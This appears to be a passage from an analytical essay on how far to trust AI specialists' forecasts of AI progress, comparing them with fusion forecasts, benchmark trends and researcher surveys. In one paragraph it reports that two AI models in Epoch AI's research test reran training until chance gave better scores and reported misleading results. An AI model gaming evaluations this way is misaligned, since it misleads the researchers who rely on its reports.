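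Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is closer to the original forecast, but METR had changed its tasks, so the figure does not show which forecast was better.

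The fusion planners of 1976 never got a proper test of their technical assumptions, whereas Greenblatt and Cotra had test results within a year and both publicly changed their minds.

Forecast dates for AI have also tended to move earlier in recent years, unlike those in the four fields. Steady recruitment of optimists would not cause this shift by itself, so AI specialists seem to be responding to something else, which might be evidence or one another's enthusiasm. The expected wait for fusion also shortened after 2006, as private money arrived, but no fusion power plant has been built yet.

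### Test scores and real research

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results, whereas much research has unclear goals and requires working with other people. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

OpenAI has measured how its agents perform on tasks assigned by its researchers. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but, as Udinmwen reports, failed 75% of those that involved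 writing code for running finished models.

If the typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula puts the 50% time horizon for this real work at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. But the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because it fits each curve to two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of those points. Still, these data show rapid progress if an agent needs to be right only half the time, but very little if it needs to be right four times out of five.

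Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. Extending METR's trend with scores from other tests gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes).

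The gap is real, but Naam probably exaggerates it. METR's 27-hour horizon in November was for 50% success, and the 80% horizon must be shorter. METR also times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their projects well, so two hours of their work may be harder than a two-hour METR task. Comparing the 50% horizons reduces the gap from a factor of 133 to about 12. That is still large enough to mislead anyone who treats METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can take over from an employee.

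Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested whether models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

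Both models also reported misleading results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in their training data did better but still fell short of the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

This was a hard test, and it compared AI with a single human technique. Epoch AI chose a published success, but many ideas that human researchers try fail. A fairer comparison would give the same budget to several human teams and count how many matched the paper. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

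Other tests of judgment had similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while those from a year before were clearly below it. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

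Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can automatically reward a model for correct ones. If so, fast progress there is weaker evidence of progress in work that nobody can score quickly.

### Why fusion is still a fair comparison

Fusion physicists also had a measure that rose very fast, the triple product, but it left out much of what a power station needs. METR's time horizon could be incomplete in the same way, and could keep rising for years while poor judgment or unreliability prevents AI from doing most jobs. In 1978 a fusion enthusiast could extrapolate from nine years of excellent data, a longer period than the current run of fast growth in AI.

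Fusion's trend broke partly because governments would not pay for larger machines. AI companies also depend on expensive construction, because training the largest models takes huge data centres. If investors refused to pay for the next ones, many forecast dates for AI would prove to have been conditional on funding, as the dates in the 1976 fusion plan were. But AI progress does not depend entirely on construction. Epoch AI's experiment cost thousands of dollars per model, which is far too little to test a new fusion reactor.

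There is some evidence about what happens when AI does more of the research but computing power does not grow to match. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up, although this was not a controlled experiment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent such a speed-up. A shortage could still slow progress later, Davidson added, especially if the best new methods work only in very large models.

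The endpoint is less clear for AI than for fusion. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Datadog's *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI* (2019), defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can disagree about what counts as "most" and about whether a system that needs frequent checking is autonomous. RAND's panels in 1964 asked about a machine that would score above 150 on an IQ test. Such machines now exist, but specialists still argue about when general AI will come. A company could announce success by choosing an easy definition, much as Helion reworded its goal for Polaris. Two specialists with different dates may have different machines in mind, as the five people in Wired's 1995 poll probably did.

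The people who publish evidence about AI often benefit from it. OpenAI reports its own agents' success rate, and a high rate may attract investors and customers. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, but the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude. Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed but could not fully describe what they covered. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory had similar control over its early outside reviews.

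Incentives in AI can favour alarming news as well as reassuring news. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published an account of its faster research on the same weekend in September that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Faster research is good news for investors but alarms people worried about safety, so people with opposite aims can have reason to emphasise the same early date.

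### Three groups of AI specialists

AI specialists did not all enter the field in the same way. Machine-learning researchers in general, staff at laboratories trying to build general AI, and safety researchers probably differ in how much their beliefs about AI drew them to the field and in what evidence they can see.

Machine-learning researchers include people who work on medical images, translation or fraud detection. Many of these people may have chosen the field for its pay or its mathematics, without any opinion about general AI. If only a fifth of machine-learning researchers joined because they expected an early breakthrough, as the optimistic students did in the worked example, and the rest had ordinary views, the selection gap before any learning would be about 7 years instead of 34. On general AI, these researchers are in some ways closer to adjacent scientists. They can follow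 the evidence, but they may rarely think about how a narrow system would become general, and most have no access to unreleased models.

Laboratory staff have a stronger reason to be optimistic. OpenAI's mission referred to general AI in 2019, when its systems were far from it. Someone who thought general AI was two centuries away would have had little reason to help found such a company, and less reason than others to join it. Now that the laboratories sell popular products and pay well, newer staff may be less strongly selected for believing that general AI is near than the founders were. But employees can own shares, which gives them a financial interest in optimism whatever they believed when they joined.

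Staff see things that outsiders cannot, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they also see the failures. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's report complained about "AI slop" and their agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but gave agents some of the credit for key insights behind its successor. One had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. People who work with a technology every day can be expected to have such mixed views, so a chief executive's public forecast may be a poor summary of what the staff think.

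AI safety researchers resemble the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who took up their subject because it alarmed them. So when safety researchers give the same early date as a laboratory's founder, the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Yet safety researchers have better habits than the nanotechnology campaigners had. Greenblatt and Cotra forecast a number that others would soon measure, then published their errors. METR also publishes results that make AI look weak, such as the useless test designs, even though alarm about AI presumably motivates many of its staff. These habits reduce the influence of whatever belief brought these people to the field, at least for forecasts of the next year or two.

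### Where evidence should outweigh belief

Specialists' forecasts of how the next AI models will do on programming tests probably depend heavily on evidence. Independent groups publish results every few months, and Cotra's forecast shows that a specialist can be too cautious. Self-selection should therefore have little effect on these forecasts.

The weight is probably moderate for the date when AI could carry out research projects without people. OpenAI's record of delegated tasks and Epoch AI's experiment are both relevant, but the first covers a changing mix of tasks and the second tested a single technique. The weight is probably low for general AI. As in SETI, specialists can observe constantly, but what they observe is only loosely related to the quantity they most want to know. A forecaster must still guess whether progress on checkable tasks will extend to tasks that require judgment,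 whether funding for data centres will last, and how much of the world's work counts as "most".

Suppose the weight is 0.9 for programming and 0.3 for general AI. By the earlier formula, evidence would remove 90% of the initial selection gap from a programming forecast but only 30% from a general AI forecast. The same person could therefore deserve much more trust about next year's models than about the decade in which general AI will arrive.

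Two posts from November 2026 show how much room for disagreement remains. On 12 November Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and he moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation. Nine days later Naam concluded that real-world progress was much slower than forecast. Davidson emphasised METR's study of Anthropic, while Naam emphasised figures from OpenAI and Google, so their disagreement need not be due to self-selection. Naam complained that the redactions prevented outsiders from judging Anthropic's progress. Epoch AI plans to expand its research test and repeat it, which could narrow the disagreement without access to company secrets.

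## AI specialists' forecasts and how far to discount them

The usual figure for self-selection bias in AI forecasts is about two decades. AI Impacts derived it in 2015 from predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group in California, had collected. Researchers working on general AI typically gave dates about 20 years earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts treated this gap between the two groups as roughly the most that self-selection could explain.

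### Where the two decades come from

Wishful thinking, the planning fallacy and self-serving bias could all make general-AI researchers give earlier dates. If every other cause also makes their dates earlier, self-selection explains at most the whole gap, and probably less.

The 20-year gap between general-AI researchers' forecasts and others' may not be an upper limit on self-selection bias, because the researchers' knowledge also affects their forecasts. AI Impacts admitted that this knowledge could make their dates earlier or later. If they have noticed advances that others missed, knowledge could explain the whole gap and self-selection none of it. But if self-selection makes their dates 30 years earlier and familiarity with the obstacles makes them 10 years later, the gap is still 20 years, while the bias is 30.

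AI Impacts also pointed out that optimists distort an average only if they contribute more than their share of the predictions. Since 2000, the collection had 13 statements from general-AI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. If the general-AI researchers' dates are 20 years earlier on average, the average of all 29 is nine years earlier than the other researchers' average. If general-AI researchers were 5% of the field, a representative average would be only one year earlier, so over-representation would make the published average eight years too early as a summary of the field's opinion.

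The estimate rests on very few statements. AI Impacts thought that the forecasts of AI researchers and other people differed by another several decades, but its collection had only six statements since 2000 from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. There seems to be no better figure, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still cites AI Impacts for the warning that surveys may include too many optimists.

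### People who publish dates

In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked people working in or around AI when machines would reach the level of an adult human. According to Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, nobody said five years, one person said 10 years, 16 people said 20 years, 20 people said 50 years, and 26 people said more than 50 years.

The 17 people who expected success by 1993 were wrong. The median answer was 50 years, or 2023, which looks far more reasonable now than it would have in 2000. Sotala contrasted these cautious answers with the earlier dates in published predictions and suggested that people who publish a date are more optimistic than their field, though Sotala called the poll a single data point. If so, published forecasters have selected themselves twice, first by entering the field and then by publishing a date.

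*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. It found no evidence that specialists' dates differed from those of non-specialists. Over a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern. The paper also found no sign that people predicted AI would arrive just in time to save them from death, so Shostak's joke about SETI astronomers and their retirement dates does not seem to apply to AI.

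This appears to contradict AI Impacts, which also used predictions collected by MIRI. But outsiders who publish a date for AI have selected themselves too. AI Impacts found that futurists were slightly more optimistic than even general-AI researchers, though from a small sample. Specialists and published outsiders could therefore give similar dates and both still be more optimistic than people who never published one.

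Armstrong and colleagues expected AI predictions to be poor because forecasters got almost no feedback. They also used the 1955 Dartmouth College proposal to show how capable people can go wrong without being obviously reckless. Four researchers proposed that ten people spend a summer working on machines that could use language and form abstractions, and they expected a significant advance on at least one such problem. The organisers had long experience of computing and divided the problem sensibly. But computers already did calculations that few people could manage, so it was natural to assume that understanding English, which any child can do, would be easier still.

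Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade. Optimists may have been more likely to join the Dartmouth group, but Armstrong and colleagues identified a different error, which was that the group had a bad model of which tasks are hard.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce the second kind of self-selection because researchers don't have to volunteer a date in print. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption.

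Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Similar surveys had put the 50% date at 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so it moved only one year earlier over those six years, then 13 years earlier in about a year.

Most of these respondents were machine-learning researchers in general, so self-selection should be fairly weak. But small changes in the question changed their answers a lot.

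| Comparison | Forecast for even odds |
|---|---|
| Asked for a year, given a probability | 17 years away |
| Asked for a probability, given a year | 34 years away |
| Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the last two dates should be close. Adding AI Impacts' full 20 years to the earlier date gives 2067, which is still 49 years before the later date from the same field. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest, so forecasts can differ by a decade without any difference in specialism.

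About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of the results that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but within each group, people with strong views about AI could still have been more likely to respond.

### Milestones that came early

For some years the researchers' forecasts looked fairly good. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey with progress up to 2023 and reported a first impression that the 352 respondents had been "just right". AI had begun to write high school essays but still could not fold laundry or master Angry Birds. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 tasks covered in 2016 had later forecast dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

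AI then advanced in mathematics much faster than the researchers expected. In 2023 they thought AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals by 2045 and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by December 2024 the median forecast for a famous open problem had slipped to about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

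Other milestones in the 2023 survey have not been reached in the same way. The researchers forecast that AI would take 19 years to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and the tests by Epoch AI and METR suggest that it still lacks some of the necessary judgment. How accurate the survey looks overall would depend heavily on how many of its questions were about mathematics.

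In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The panel includes AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The 277 specialists in *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Some answers were low because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

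The specialists included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. All these groups gave similar answers, as did the superforecasters and the public. If self-selection had strongly affected the answers to this question, the computer scientists and industry professionals should have been noticeably more hopeful than the others.

Panellists with high forecasts often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, who had said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI having anything serious to contribute. OpenAI, a rival of DeepMind,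 published its solution about 20 months after the chief executive's statement. He had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but the date he suggested was close to the actual one.

### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity for 169 specialists and superforecasters. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's scores on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

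| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the specialists were less surprised. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one surprise than four, which favours the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

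The climate questions had the opposite result. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists forecast that machines would remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters forecast 32 times as much. Specialists were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

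Superforecasters have since moved towards the AI specialists. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap halved. Real knowledge among the specialists would produce this kind of movement, although both groups could also have absorbed the same public excitement.

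The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives dates for general AI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Specialists gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The 20% chance that it does not happen this century moves the specialists' even-odds date to about 2057.

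On this question the specialists forecast a slightly later date than the superforecasters did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists' forecasts are two decades too early relative to those of careful outsiders. But the panel's specialists included many economists and policy researchers, so the figures do not show what AI laboratory staff would forecast.

### Dates that came too early

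The most prominent AI specialists have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known forecasts. By September it had graded five, of which four had missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them.
- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
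- Elon Musk forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site looks for the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is no guide to how accurate ordinary specialists are. The four misses also differ. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and hospitals still have too few. Hinton's advice about radiologists depended on what hospitals would do, not only on how well software could read a scan, and a computer scientist has no special knowledge of hospitals. Altman's forecast looks about a year early, since agents were doing a good deal of work for OpenAI's researchers by October 2026.

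Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI specialists had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. They have a strong incentive to give early dates, yet this discount at most triples the wait.

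Todd argued in March 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, but he published his own errors. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. Other forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which the median forecast was about right on most tests and too low on one.

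### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI is very likely to destroy humanity, and some readers had adopted similar estimates partly out of respect for him. In a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that they should first examine Yudkowsky's whole record. He questioned Yudkowsky's judgment by citing a 1999 forecast, in which Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI had much the same structure, with a technology that arrives suddenly and kills everyone unless somebody prevents it.

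Critics replied that Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999, which Garfinkel had acknowledged, and that he had since disowned his early writing. The second point has some force because he disowned it before 2010, so he was not excusing a forecast that had already failed. Readers who defer to his current judgment are relying on someone who has recognised one large error, but they still have to decide whether he corrected the habit that led to it.

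The critics also complained that Garfinkel had chosen unflattering examples. Judging specialists by fusion alone has the same problem, and a fair list of Yudkowsky's forecasts would include some successes. In a public exchange, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave 8%. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a hit for Yudkowsky, which is generous because he may have thought the event unlikely. Still, the result was about twice as likely under his forecast as under Christiano's.

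Garfinkel's argument is a good reason to check how one person arrived at a probability before adopting it. It does not show how many years to add to that person's forecast dates, let alone to a whole field's.

### If a specialist says five years

Suppose a specialist says that general AI is five years away. One way to correct the forecast is to assume that the remaining time will shrink as slowly as it did in fusion forecasts:

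corrected wait = stated wait / yearly fall in the remaining time

In the fusion review by Takeda and colleagues, the forecast time remaining fell by 0.43 years per year for commercial plants and 0.25 for demonstration plants. At those rates, a forecast of five years would mean a wait of about 12 years (5/0.43) or 20 years (5/0.25). The same calculation with the AI researcher surveys gives a wait shorter than the forecast, because the forecast dates moved earlier.

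| Record used | Yearly fall in remaining time | "Five years" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, demonstration plants | 0.25 years | 20 years |
| Fusion, commercial plants | 0.43 years | 12 years |
| A date that never moves | 1 year | 5 years |
| AI researchers, 2016 to 2022 | 1.2 years | 4.3 years |
| AI researchers, 2016 to 2023 | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| AI researchers, 2022 to 2023 | 14 years | 4 months |

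The correction has opposite signs in the fusion rows and the AI rows. The last three rows differ greatly even though they come from the same series of surveys. Adding AI Impacts' two decades instead would turn five years into 25.

The fusion rows are less precise than they look. Within the rough 95% interval for commercial plants, a forecast of "five years" could be adjusted to anything from 4.7 years to never. Applying fusion's slopes to AI also assumes that AI will meet similar trouble, which is the point in dispute.

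The AI rows fail for a different reason. In 2023 the researchers' date was 24 years away. If the remaining time had kept falling by 14 years per year, it would have reached zero in mid-2025. Yet in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists still put general AI 24 years away. Together, the two figures would suggest that the date recedes by one year every year, as fusion dates are said to do. But the two groups answered different questions, so this apparent trend is no more reliable than the others.

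All these slopes measure how opinions change, and forecasters can move their dates earlier without the technology getting any closer. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year, whatever happens in the meantime, should give it now.

Some specialists' dates are still moving quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a superhuman AI researcher, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress gave even odds of this happening before 2029. In November, they all thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Multiplying or dividing their date by a slope would ignore that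 evidence. A reader who doubts METR's estimate can instead adjust the forecast directly.

### Why the discount does not apply to harm

Moving a specialist's date later does not by itself justify lowering the specialist's estimate of harm by the same proportion. The chance of a catastrophe from general AI by a given year is the chance that the technology arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Moving the date later lowers only the first number, by an amount that depends on the year chosen.

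| | Chance of arrival | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years, before discount | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Within five years, after discount | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| By 2100, before discount | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| By 2100, after discount | 90% | 10% | 9% |

In this invented example, the discount removes most of the risk in the next five years but hardly any of the risk this century. A later arrival might also lower the chance of catastrophe by leaving more time for safety research, but past errors about dates do not show by how much.

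Self-selection could bias estimates of harm in either direction. Someone who joins an AI company because they expect great benefits may underrate the dangers, while someone who joins a safety group out of alarm may overrate them. Researchers can evidently expect rapid progress and still worry about it. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a later survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

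A good record on short-range questions is not enough to decide whose estimate of harm to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its panel about smaller harms, including losses from cybercrime, as well as catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Researchers will be able to score the cybercrime forecasts much sooner, and could then start to measure bias in forecasts of harm directly.
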